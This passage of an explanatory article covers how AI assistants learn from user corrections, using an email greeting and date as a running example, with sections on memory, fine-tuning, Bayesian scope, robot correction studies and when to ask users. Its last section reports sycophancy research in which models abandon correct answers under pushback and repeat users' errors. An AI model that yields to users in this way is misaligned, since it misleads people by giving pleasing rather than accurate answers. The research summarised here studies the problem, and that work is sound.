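# Overfitting and Mirroring When AI Systems Learn from User Corrections

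## User corrections and the ways a system learns from them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which generate text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of it. Those probabilities depend on the text the model receives and on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Users are often dissatisfied with the output and rewrite a sentence, object to a claim or rephrase their request. These acts are user corrections, which indicate that an output is unsatisfactory and show or imply a better one. Developers value them as training material because users produce them for free while doing their own work. They are also hard to interpret, because users rarely explain why they changed a draft or whether the same change should apply next time.

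Suppose a user asks an assistant to draft an email to a client. The draft opens with "Hey" and confirms a meeting on 12 March. The user changes "Hey" to "Dear" and the date to 13 March, then sends the email. The new greeting is a stylistic correction, one that changes tone, length, format or wording but not factual content. The new date is harder to classify. The assistant may have misread the calendar, or the draft may have been right and the user has since moved the meeting or typed the wrong day. The two changes probably also differ in scope, the set of future situations to which a correction should apply. "Dear" might suit this client, all clients or every email the user writes, whereas the date concerns one meeting.

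### How users signal that something is wrong

Changing the text of the email is a direct edit, which records exactly what the user wanted instead. An approval signal, such as a thumbs-up, provides much less information because it shows whether the user was pleased but not why. A thumbs-down on the draft would not show whether the user disliked the greeting or the date.

Chat users often have no draft to edit, so they put their corrections into words. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sorted such remarks into five types and counted them by hand in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with 25 language models. After they removed non-English and offensive conversations, 223 remained, and 77 of these contained a total of 101 cases of feedback. The examples in the table apply the five types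 to the email.

| Type of feedback | What it might look like for the email | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "Write a formal email to my client about the meeting." | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Is the 12th really the right day?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error, with a fix | "No, the meeting is on the 13th." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a fix | "That date is wrong." | 13 |
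| Praise | "Great, thank you!" | 9 |

Some kinds of feedback are far more useful than others. A rephrased request doesn't mention the failed answer, so a reader needs the whole conversation to recognise it as a complaint. A request for clarification falls between complaint and praise, because it suggests that the answer was on the right track but lacked something. Remarks that point out an error vary in how much detail they give. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) included this variation in an experiment in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, using simulated feedback that either gave the fix, named the problem or stated only that the response was wrong.

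Praise is rare in these logs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to search the full collection, and it flagged about 174,000 pieces of feedback, with about 15 times as many negative as positive. That ratio is rough, since fewer than half of the model's finds matched the hand labels in the test sample. Still, one would expect little praise, because users get a better answer by correcting an assistant but gain nothing by thanking it.

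Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in just over a hundred conversations and found feedback in more than half of the messages at later turns. Most of the conversations came from the LMSYS sample, where earlier annotators had already found feedback, which inflates the rate. Feedback was even more common in the other 34, which were drawn at random from WildChat, a log of people using GPT models for daily tasks, but 34 conversations is a small sample.

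Coding logs show a similar pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions with coding agents, assistants that edit files and run commands by themselves. Developers pushed back with a correction, a rejection or a report of failure after roughly 46% of prompts, or about half if interruptions are counted. These developers chose to publish their session logs, so they are early adopters and perhaps fussier than most.

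Conversation logs miss the corrections people make by editing the output themselves. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of about 1,000 developers at Google. After accepting a change from an assistant, they went on to edit the code directly 62% of the time and prompted the assistant again only 12% of the time. The paper's own dataset follows 1,141 developers as they rework AI-written code. A language model classified 56% of the recorded edits as changing what the code does, 14% as improving its quality, 10% as customising details such as names and values, and 9% as removing the AI's contribution. In code, at least, substantive changes far outnumber stylistic ones like replacing "Hey" with "Dear".

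Many users make no corrections. Liang and colleagues found that developers abandoned 31% of AI completions within 15 minutes, and that in 36% of cases developers had added less than 5% of the final code themselves. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into the version the user saved, and users chose not to keep most of the rest. A deletion shows only that something was unsatisfactory. An untouched draft is also weak evidence that the user was satisfied, since a user in a hurry may well send the email with "Hey" in it. Microsoft's design guidance for AI products warns that repeated correction can be more work for users than doing the task themselves.

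### Four routes from a correction to later behaviour

The effect of a correction depends on where the software puts it. In the simplest case, the correction stays in the current conversation. A language model computes each reply from the conversation so far, so if the user writes "use Dear, not Hey", that sentence is part of the input for the next draft. The model's weights do not change, and the correction does not affect later conversations or other users. If the user instead fixes the greeting in a separate mail program, the assistant's next draft may open with "Hey" again, because the correction never entered the conversation. ChatGPT's temporary chats are designed to keep corrections within the conversation. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says that a temporary chat creates no memories and that it does not use the chat to improve its models unless the user saves it.

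Software with stored memory keeps notes about the user outside the model and adds the relevant ones to later conversations, so a correction can last beyond the conversation in which it was made. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page, describes both saved memories and information that the system derives from past chats. Saved memories stay until the user deletes them, while details from past chats can change as the system revises what is useful to remember. Deleting the chat in which a memory arose does not necessarily delete the memory. A note such as "prefers formal greetings" would therefore affect only one user, but possibly for years and in conversations that have nothing to do with the client. The user can ask what ChatGPT remembers and correct an entry, although the summary may leave things out.

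A developer can also train the model on the correction, which changes the model's weights. The change lasts until someone retrains the model or goes back to an earlier copy, and it affects everyone who uses the updated copy. If the developer keeps a separate copy for one user or firm, the change affects only that user or firm. Users can't find the correction in the weights and delete it, because training spreads the change over many numbers that also affect other behaviour.

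The longest route goes through a reward model, which is trained to predict which responses people prefer. The developer collects many comparisons between responses, fits the reward model to them, and uses its scores to train the assistant on new requests. One user's "Dear" is a single comparison among thousands and may have no visible effect. But if thousands of users make the same change, the reward model may score formal greetings higher in general, and the assistant will write "Dear" for people who never corrected anything and would have preferred "Hey". The effect lasts as long as the resulting assistant is in use, and longer if the developer reuses the reward model to train its successors.

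A system can learn from a single correction in several of these ways. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. It does not do so by default for business, enterprise and education workspaces. A person who changes a greeting sees little of how the correction is used. Microsoft recommends that designers let users edit an AI system's output and make clear that the system will learn from the edit.

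How far a correction travels matters because many corrections are personal. In one conversation examined by Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026), a user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. That correction suits this user but shouldn't apply to every pasta recipe. The researchers had a language model judge whether each piece of real feedback should apply to all future users who ask the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% should. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of these judgments. By that estimate, a developer who trained a shared model on every correction in the log would impose one person's wishes on everyone about half the time.

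### One edit read as an answer, a preference or a cost

Training on the email requires writing the correction in a form an algorithm can use. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, represent an edit as a triple (x, y, y'). The context x is what the assistant had to work from, such as the request, the open document and the user's calendar. The response y is the draft with "Hey" and 12 March, and y' is the version with "Dear" and 13 March. If the user changes nothing, y' equals y. They treat the language model as a policy π, a rule that assigns each response y a probability π(y | x) in context x.

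Training can treat the edited text, y', as the target output. The algorithm then raises the average of log π(y' | x) over all logged edits, which makes the policy more likely to produce y'. The policy learns from all of y', including the sentences the user left unchanged. Misra and colleagues point out that people may improve a draft only partially, so y' can still be far from the best answer.

A more modest reading is that the user prefers y' to y. One way to train on this is Direct Preference Optimization, which compares the policy with a reference model π_ref, here the model that wrote the original draft. It pushes the policy to make the following difference large:

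log [π(y' | x) / π_ref(y' | x)] − log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

In words, the edited email should gain more probability, relative to its starting probability, than the original does. This no longer assumes that y' is ideal, but it still compares whole emails and doesn't separate the greeting from the date.

The size of an edit can also serve as a penalty. A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Counted in characters, changing "Hey" to "Dear" scores 3 and changing "12" to "13" scores 1, even though a wrong date could send the client to an empty office. Misra and colleagues count word fragments instead of characters, but this still measures how much the user rewrote and not how important the changes were. From many such edits, a developer can fit a model that predicts how much editing a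 response would need, then train the policy to keep that prediction low. This is the same method as training with a reward model, except that the policy minimizes the predicted score instead of maximizing it. The predictions may be poor for responses unlike those in the log, and training can move the policy towards such responses.

All this depends on which version the log records as y'. Liang and colleagues followed developers who went through a median of four recorded versions of each AI completion, so an early snapshot may contain an unfinished change.

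Misra and colleagues' theory also assumes that the more probable y' is than y under the optimal policy, the more often users change y into y' rather than the reverse. But they define the optimal policy in terms of how much users edit its responses, so a better response is roughly one that users change less. That works well for greetings, which are mostly a matter of the user's taste. For the date, the same objective does not distinguish a true correction from a mistake that the user would make every time.

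### Overfitting, mirroring and calibration

A model overfits when it fits the examples it has seen so closely that it does worse on other cases. If it trains too hard on this one email, it might begin every message with "Dear" or put 13 March into drafts about other meetings.

One common restraint is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, a training term that penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model. In the objective of Misra and colleagues, it takes the form β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], averaged over the policy's own responses and added to the expected edit cost. A larger β makes the penalty stronger. Suppose the reference model opens with "Hey" 80% of the time and "Dear" 20% of the time, and that "Hey" has an edit cost of 3 and "Dear" has none. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(−cost/β) and rescales the results so they sum to one. With β = 1,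 it writes "Dear" about 83% of the time. With β = 10, it writes "Dear" only about 25% of the time, close to the reference model's 20%. The penalty restrains both wanted and unwanted changes, so it limits the damage from a misread correction but also slows the learning of a good one.

Mirroring means reflecting a user's style, views or self-image back to them. Some mirroring is good service. A user who asks for formal emails should get them, and an assistant that keeps writing "Hey" after repeated corrections is ignoring good evidence. Mirroring or agreement becomes sycophancy when it goes beyond what accuracy or the user's interest warrants, as when the calendar shows 12 March but the assistant silently adopts the user's 13 March in every later document. Over-personalisation means using information about a user where it is irrelevant or harmful to the answer, for instance when the "Dear"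 meant for a client turns up in a birthday message to the user's brother.

Familiarity, or how expected a text is to its reader, is another source of trouble. Researchers often measure it as the probability that a language model assigns to the text. "Dear" may look right to this user partly because business letters traditionally open that way. That is a fair reason to prefer a greeting, but familiarity does not make a claim more likely to be true.

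Calibration has two senses. Confidence calibration means that an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Update calibration means matching the size and scope of a change to the evidence for it. An assistant could be well calibrated about the meeting date, rightly giving 12 March a 70% chance, and still conclude from one edited greeting that the user wants formality everywhere. A proportionate response to the edited email might be to open the next message to the same client with "Dear" and ask which day the meeting is.

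## What a single correction shows and how far to apply it

The assistant can't tell from the change of "Hey" to "Dear" how broadly to apply it, because a user with a narrow preference and a user with a broad one would make the same edit. It has to rely on what it already knows about such preferences, wait for evidence from other emails, or ask.

### Three possible scopes for one greeting

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine prior knowledge with new evidence. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability. The rule multiplies that prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the new observation if the hypothesis is true. It then rescales the results so they sum to one.

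Suppose the assistant considers three scopes for "Dear": this email only, client emails, and all writing. In the illustrative numbers below, the narrowest scope has the highest prior, on the assumption that most edits to a draft concern only that draft.

| Observation | Likelihoods, in column order | This email only | Client emails | All writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
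| User changes "Hey" to "Dear" in the first client email | all equal | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| User makes the same change in a second client email | 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| User leaves "Hey" in an email to a colleague | 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.04 |

All three scopes predict the first edit equally well, so it doesn't change their probabilities. The second edit gives products of 0.10, 0.315 and 0.135, and dividing each by their sum, 0.55, gives the third row. This edit counts heavily against "this email only", but the odds of "client emails" to "all writing" remain 7 to 3. Ten more client emails wouldn't change those odds. The email to the colleague does, because the two scopes predict different behaviour there.

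Under these probabilities, the chance that the user would change "Hey" in a message to a colleague is about 37% after two edited client emails. It falls to about 23% once the user has left one such greeting alone. An assistant that had assumed after the first edit that the preference covered all writing would have opened the colleague's email with "Dear". If the user had tolerated that, the assistant would not have seen the user leave "Hey" alone, which is evidence against its guess.

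The result depends on how attentively the user reads. The likelihood of 0.1 applies only if someone who wants "Dear" everywhere would rarely let "Hey" pass. If a hurried user would let it pass 40% of the time, the probability of "all writing" falls only to 0.14 instead of 0.04.

Systems that store preferences can easily skip this reasoning and record the broadest interpretation of a correction. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how stored memories affect answers, has a label for memories that turn a requirement for one task into a standing preference. Applying one user's feedback to others calls for the same caution, since only about half of the natural feedback that Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined seemed suitable for everyone. Even a preference with the right scope sometimes has to be set aside, and *PairPref* (2026) tests whether assistants recognise when.

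### How strongly to hold a preference

Knowing that a preference covers client emails doesn't settle how formal those emails should be. Suppose formality runs from 0 to 10 and the typical user wants 5. Each correction reveals this user's ideal level with some noise, because people edit in a hurry or react to a particular recipient. If both the noise and the differences between users follow a bell curve, the best estimate is a weighted average:

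estimate = [n / (n + k)] × (average of the user's n corrections) + [k / (n + k)] × (typical user's level)

Here k is the noise variance (how much one user's corrections scatter) divided by the prior variance (how much users differ from each other). Statisticians call this method shrinkage because it pulls the estimate from the raw average towards the typical value.

With k = 4, one correction gets a weight of 0.2, four get 0.5 and sixteen get 0.8. If the user's corrections average 9 on the formality scale, the assistant should aim for 5.8 after one correction, 7 after four and 8.2 after sixteen. The assistant should learn some preferences faster. Users differ widely over British and American spelling, but each user is usually consistent, so k might be 0.1, which would give a single correction a weight of about 0.91.

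The rule counts independent corrections, but many corrections are not independent. Sixteen edits to emails in one tense negotiation may all reflect the same tension. If the noise in any two of them has a correlation of 0.5, they carry as much information as about 1.9 independent corrections, and their weight with k = 4 drops from 0.8 to about 0.32. Corrections to client emails also should not count toward n for emails to colleagues unless the assistant has reason to think the preference covers both.

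### Corrections as noisy choices

The email example simply assumes its likelihoods. One way to derive them is to treat a correction as a choice that is usually, but not always, the best one for the person. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this idea to put many kinds of human feedback into one formula:

P(c* | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

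C is the set of options open to the person, c* is the option they chose, and the sum runs over every option c in C. The function ψ maps each option to the behaviour it leads to, which for an edit would be the finished email. The reward r measures how good that behaviour is by the person's own standards.

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably people choose the better option. It is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of a KL penalty. Suppose the only options are "Hey" and "Dear", and "Dear" is better by one unit of reward. With β = 0, the person chooses at random and picks "Dear" half the time. With β = 1 they pick it 73% of the time, and with β = 3 about 95%. In the email example, a likelihood of 0.9 means that β times the reward difference is about 2.2.

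To learn from a choice, the system uses this formula as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, so each possible reward function gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the choice. A high β makes each correction strong evidence. At the extreme, the system rules out any reward function that scores an alternative above the chosen option. A low β allows for user mistakes, so the system needs more corrections to reach the same conclusion.

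What a correction shows also depends on the options the person passed over. Jeon and colleagues describe two ways to read a physical correction to a robot. The system can assume that the person chose from every adjustment they could have made, or that they only compared the original movement with the improved one. In the email, if the user could have changed anything, leaving "Cheers" at the bottom is evidence that "Cheers" is acceptable. That conclusion would be wrong for a user who was on a phone and looked only at the top of the message. Jeon and colleagues warn that the system doesn't observe the set of options, so it may assume the wrong set and misjudge the reward.

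### Learning one feature at a time

Corrections to robot arms are a good test of these ideas because researchers can tell participants what to teach and then check what the robot learned. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) studies a robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes the arm towards a better path. The paper extends earlier conference papers by Bajcsy and colleagues.

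The robot scores each path with a few features, such as the cup's height above the table and its angle. Each feature has a weight, and the robot follows the path with the highest weighted total. When someone pushes the arm, the software bends the planned path in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path the person intended. It then updates the weights θ:

new θ = old θ + α × (features of the intended path − features of the planned path)

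The learning rate α sets the size of the update. If the push brought the cup closer to the table, the robot gives more weight to keeping the cup close to the table and plans the rest of its movement accordingly. The robot can also learn things the person never meant to teach. Someone who pushes the arm down may tilt the cup by accident, and the robot will learn from the tilt as if it were deliberate.

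The alternative is to update only the weight of the feature that each push changed the most, after putting all features on a common scale. In a simulation with a clumsy person who kept pulling the cup towards their own body, this reduced the average number of moments at which the person had to intervene from 5.24 to 3.56. With a simulated person who corrected perfectly, the two rules behaved identically.

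In one of two user studies by Losey and colleagues, ten participants compared a robot that learned from pushes with one that gave way and then returned to its old path. Participants spent less time and force on the learning robot. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well it understood them at 5.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the other robot, but they didn't find it more predictable.

In the other study, twelve participants tried both update rules. When the height and angle of the cup were both wrong, updating one feature at a time produced final weights closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, the one-feature rule protected the angle, which was already right, but the robot learned the height less accurately. In both tasks the rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned, but they didn't take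 less time or use less force.

The rule assumes a single change, but it did better when two were necessary. It can handle both changes because the robot picks a feature again at each moment, so a person can fix the height and then the angle. Losey and colleagues suspect that the rule helps more as the teaching task becomes more complex, but a study with two tasks and twelve people can't establish that.

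For the email, updating everything would mean learning from one edit that the user prefers both formal greetings and later dates. Picking the largest change is harder with text than with a robot arm, because a greeting and a date have no common scale. Software can instead separate the changes by type. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant that drafts outreach emails. The assistant prompts a language model to summarise edits to format and style and to ignore edits to content, such as dates. Each summary also records the context, for instance that the user replaced "Best regards," with "Thanks," when first writing to a particular person about available dates. With the context recorded, the decision about how widely to apply the edit can wait for more evidence.

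### When no known feature explains the correction

Both update rules assume that the robot already has a feature for whatever the person cares about. If it doesn't, the robot will fit the push to the features it has and learn something false. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by estimating β for each correction instead of fixing it in advance. A low estimate means that the push looks almost random under the robot's model, so the robot should learn little from it.

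The estimate rests on how efficient the push was. Suppose a push brings the cup 10 centimetres closer to the table. If the person pushed straight down, closeness to the table is a good explanation. If they pushed mostly sideways, they were probably after something else, since a much smaller push would have had the same effect on the height. The software calculates the smallest push u* that would have produced the same change in the known features and compares it with the actual push u:

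estimated β = d / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here d is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, λ is the weight the model puts on human effort, and ‖u‖² measures the size of the push. The estimate falls as the effort unexplained by the known features grows.

The software converts this estimate into a probability that the known features explain the push, using recorded pushes from people whose intentions the researchers knew. It combines that probability with how well the current weights fit the push to get a factor p between 0 and 1, then multiplies the usual update by p. The robot therefore learns almost as before when p is near 1 and keeps nearly the same weights when p is near 0.

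Twelve people tested the method on four tasks. In two, the robot had the relevant feature, and estimating β made no significant difference to how close the robot came to the desired movement. In the other two, it lacked the feature, and estimating β brought the robot significantly closer than fixing it did. Participants also reported less unintended learning. They didn't rate the robot as better at completing the task, which makes sense because ignoring a misunderstood correction doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted.

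The method can also be confident in a wrong inference. In a separate test, people guided the arm through a whole movement while keeping the cup away from their bodies, a goal for which the robot had no feature. From one starting position, some of these movements also kept the cup away from a laptop, for which the robot did have a feature. From one such movement, the method inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Its confidence was lower when all twelve people's movements were combined, because some people had ignored the laptop.

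The greeting could mislead an assistant in the same way. Perhaps the user writes "Dear" to people they have never met, and both clients happened to be strangers. If the assistant considers only the three scopes in the table, "client emails" will fit the edits well, and the assistant will become more confident in it even though it is wrong. Bobu and colleagues say that the problem gets worse as the range of possible explanations grows, since some explanation will nearly always fit. Language models can describe almost any preference in words, so finding an explanation that fits a single edit is probably even weaker evidence for them than for a robot with three features. Varied evidence helps, such as an email to a client whom the user knows well.

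### Reviewing several hypotheses together

The two robot methods interpret each push separately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead has the robot reason about how several corrections relate to each other. Assistants face the same problem over much longer periods. The edits that would show how far to apply a correction may be weeks apart, and the full history may be too long for the model to read at once.

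*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for this called HypReflect. It divides the history into chunks. A language model, instructed to look for reusable preferences and avoid unsupported generalisations, writes several hypotheses about the user for each chunk and gives each hypothesis a confidence score from 1 to 5. The model then reviews the hypotheses from up to five chunks together, merges those that agree, resolves conflicts and drops those that the evidence no longer supports. As the history grows, a refined set replaces the oldest hypotheses, so the input stays short.

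HypReflect also trains the model to use the refined hypotheses. Two copies of the model receive them. The first copy also receives the user's next message, which often contains feedback, and the second learns to match the first copy's predictions without it.

The most relevant comparison is with a version that keeps one list of hypotheses and rewrites it after every chunk. Hwang and colleagues ran both versions on three tests, using three small models. One test used simulated feedback on writing style, and another used personal details from several conversations. Scores on these two are the percentage of comparisons in which a language model preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. The third test used choices between flights, and its score is the percentage predicted correctly.

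| Test (step-by-step updating / joint review) | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on writing style | 89.6 / 86.3 | 81.9 / 88.9 | 88.2 / 90.3 |
| Details from several conversations | 60.7 / 61.1 | 71.6 / 71.1 | 66.2 / 67.7 |
| Flight choices | 57.3 / 62.3 | 74.8 / 74.0 | 75.4 / 76.0 |

Joint review did better than step-by-step updating in six of the nine cases, though several of the differences are under one point. Step-by-step updating also did worse than training on the raw history in three cases, two on writing style and one on flight choices. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to errors carrying over from one rewrite to the next and to recent observations overwriting valid older ones. With a short context limit, for example, the step-by-step version of Gemma4-4B started well on writing style but got worse as the history grew.

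Bayes' rule doesn't have this weakness. The email example updated the probabilities one email at a time, but a single calculation over all the emails would have given the same answer, because the probabilities retain everything relevant from the earlier emails. Rewriting a list of sentences doesn't preserve all of that information. If the latest chunk contains only casual messages to colleagues, a model may replace "uses Dear with clients" with "prefers casual greetings", and the next rewrite can't recover the detail about clients.

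Rewriting can also broaden a preference. Hwang and colleagues compared their method with a version that merged the hypotheses without first reflecting on which to keep. In one example, the list for a cycling coach drifted towards vague preferences such as tailored, actionable advice without reflection, while their full method kept specific interests such as crowdfunding. Reflection raised average scores by 1.0 point on the personal details and 2.8 points on the flights.

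The hypotheses seem to contain useful information. Models without the special training chose flights more accurately when given the final hypotheses, by an average of 11.5 points. But the writing test used eight invented users with fixed preferences, and a language model wrote their feedback. Real users are less consistent and sometimes change their minds.

### Whether the confidence scores mean anything

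A confidence score of 4 out of 5 is useful only if hypotheses with that score hold up more often than those with a score of 2. The results above don't show this, because they measure answer quality, not the accuracy of the scores. In one published example, all four hypotheses from a chunk of history score 3 or 4, so the scores hardly separate strong evidence from weak.

Research on other kinds of stated confidence gives reason for doubt. *ConfTuner* (2025) notes that simply asking a model for its confidence often produces poorly calibrated answers. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, cites evidence that models are often systematically overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make their calibration worse. A model's internal probabilities don't settle the matter either, because they can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, and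 vice versa (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

Recommendation systems are a closer comparison, since they also deal with users' tastes. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) compared stated confidence with how often the recommended items existed in the catalogue. Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 in every condition, although accuracy varied widely between catalogues. On one dataset, the same prompt change raised one model's average confidence from 75.4 to 85.6 and lowered another's from 67.2 to 53.0, even though both models became more accurate. Stated confidence that depends this much on the wording of a prompt is a poor guide to how far an assistant should apply a correction.

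Training can help, but a model that nearly always gives the same few confidence scores is hard to improve. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning can only reward scores the model produces. It proposes a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning to change the scores the model typically gives.

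These findings mostly concern factual answers and recommendations, so they don't prove that scores for preferences are equally unreliable. A developer could check by setting aside later emails and counting how often each hypothesis predicts what the user does. If only 60% of the hypotheses with a score of 4 turn out to be right, the system should treat a 4 as a 60% chance of being right.

### When to ask the user

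The assistant could ask, "Should I use 'Dear' with all your clients?" rather than guess. Asking is worthwhile if it prevents more trouble than it causes, which depends on how uncertain the assistant is, how serious a mistake would be and how often the answer would matter.

In the email example, there is a 55% chance after the first edit that the user would want "Dear" in the next client email, so the assistant's best guess is wrong 45% of the time. If it knew the scope, it would still be wrong about 15% of the time, because the user isn't perfectly consistent. Asking about the scope therefore saves about 0.30 mistakes per client email. If an interruption is as annoying as fixing two greetings, asking is worthwhile once the user has at least seven more client emails to write. After the email to the colleague, the assistant is more certain, so asking saves only about 0.14 mistakes per email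 and takes about 15 emails to be worthwhile. Both estimates somewhat overstate the benefit of asking, because they ignore what the assistant would learn from later edits anyway.

A wrong date is different because a single one can cause serious problems, so asking about it can be worthwhile even though the answer will matter only once.

There is also a theoretical reason to do more than watch. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an observer can distinguish a user's preferences from a bias in how the user perceives results. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed at different rates. A user who overlooks a quarter of every option's successes will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose options succeed three-quarters as often, for example 60% of the time instead of 80%. An observer who sees only the choices can't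 do better than random guessing about which kind of user it is, however long they watch.

Biechy and colleagues prove that intervention can help when a user's bias depends on what they already believe, as confirmation bias does. If the observer makes the user's favoured option fail several times in a row, an unbiased user gives it up, while a user with a strong enough confirmation bias keeps choosing it. This supports the point that observation alone can't separate some explanations. For example, if a user writes only to clients, watching them can't show whether a correction applies to client emails or to all writing. But making an option fail is very different from asking a question, and the theorem doesn't show that users benefit from being asked.

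Designers can also have an assistant suggest an option instead of acting or asking. *MAESTRO* (2026) describes an assistant for booking cinema tickets that acts when the user's intent is clear, suggests an option when a preference points to one, and asks only when several options remain and nothing the user has said distinguishes them. Its instructions also require the model to keep any condition attached to a preference, since dropping the condition would make the preference apply everywhere. For the email, the assistant could open the draft with "Dear" and briefly note that it followed the earlier edit. The user can then accept or change the greeting without answering a question. These rules are a design choice and don't show that asking or suggesting saves users effort.

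Such rules also require the assistant to act on its own uncertainty. *I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that current models may fail to do this when deciding whether to answer or abstain, even after stating their confidence. Developers may therefore get better results by setting the threshold for asking in ordinary software instead of leaving it to the model.

Users also differ in how often they want to be asked before an assistant acts, and they correct assistants on this. In an example from *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about how assistants interact with people, an assistant sends a text message without checking first. The user replies that "anything going out to someone else needs to be run past me first." Here the user states the scope of the correction, unlike in the change from "Hey" to "Dear", so the assistant can apply it to the next email without guessing.

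## When the user's correction may be wrong

A user can say exactly how far a correction applies and still be wrong about the fact, as the user who changed 12 March to 13 March may have been. So a factual correction is evidence of uncertain quality, and its weight depends on how often users object to wrong answers and how often they object to right ones.

### What an objection is worth

Suppose the assistant is 90% confident that the answer is 12 March, and users object to 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. An objection is 3.5 times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one, so by Bayes' rule, the objection divides the initial odds by 3.5. Odds of 9 to 1 fall to about 2.6 to 1, or 72%, so the assistant should keep its answer but express less confidence in it. If it had started at 60%, the odds would fall from 1.5 to 1 to about 0.43 to 1, or 30%, and it should switch to 13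 March.

With these numbers, the assistant should switch whenever its initial confidence is below about 78%, assuming only two dates are possible. If the user says only that the date is wrong, 12 March may still be the most likely single day at 30%, and the assistant should check the calendar before naming another.

Always yielding to corrections and never yielding are both mistakes. Suppose users object to 20% of an assistant's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. If 90 of 100 answers are right, always yielding loses 18 right answers and repairs at most 7 wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 79% or lower. If only 60 are right, always yielding loses 12 and repairs up to 28. That could raise accuracy to 76%, while never yielding leaves it at 60%.

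The rates of 70% and 20% are invented, and real ones would vary with the user and the subject, since most people know their own appointments better than they know chemistry. If users objected equally often to right and wrong answers, an objection would carry no information. An objection from a second, independent person would lower the 72% to 42%, but the same user repeating an objection adds very little. A forwarded invitation that gives the date as 13 March should count for much more than either objection.

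### Tests that challenge an answer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on questions from five datasets. The researchers challenged each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants often apologised for right answers and sometimes replaced them with wrong ones, even after stating high confidence. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

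In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer but added "I'm really not sure". The suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. The researchers also credited famous poems to the wrong poets and asked the assistants to analyze them. The assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the real poet when asked.

Later tests vary how the user pushes back. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) scripts pushback over several turns, from gentle doubts to appeals to experts and recent surveys. *Who Flips?* (2026) uses plausible arguments for wrong answers and finds that models change their answers more readily on moral disputes, security studies and professional law than on mathematics.

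These tests share a weakness as a guide to good behaviour. The researchers decide in advance when to object, so their objections are not evidence of whether an answer is right. A model that never yields gets a perfect score on questions it initially answered correctly. An assistant that followed the 78% rule would do worse, because it would abandon every right answer in which it had only 60% confidence. A fair evaluation must also measure how often a model corrects its wrong answers.

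*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for models that revise their answers without a user, and it applies equally well here. If a model starts with accuracy a, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × share of wrong answers repaired − a × share of right answers lost

A model that is right 90% of the time ends up slightly worse if it fixes 40% of its wrong answers but makes 5% of its right ones wrong, because it gains 4 correct answers per hundred and loses 4.5. Accurate models have few mistakes to fix, so even a low rate of harmful changes can outweigh a high rate of useful ones.

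*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) measured both rates. Under pushback, the two models gave up right answers 41.8% and 43.1% of the time but switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. By the formula above, such pushback lowers accuracy if the model is initially right more than about a quarter of the time. Some of this gap is expected because a model that abandons a wrong answer can easily choose another wrong one.

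*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave models a better reason to change their answers. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked if the model was sure. When it answered incorrectly, the researchers supplied a reference note supporting the right answer. They also tried wording the same note as the user's own opinion. The table shows average rates over four datasets, in percent.

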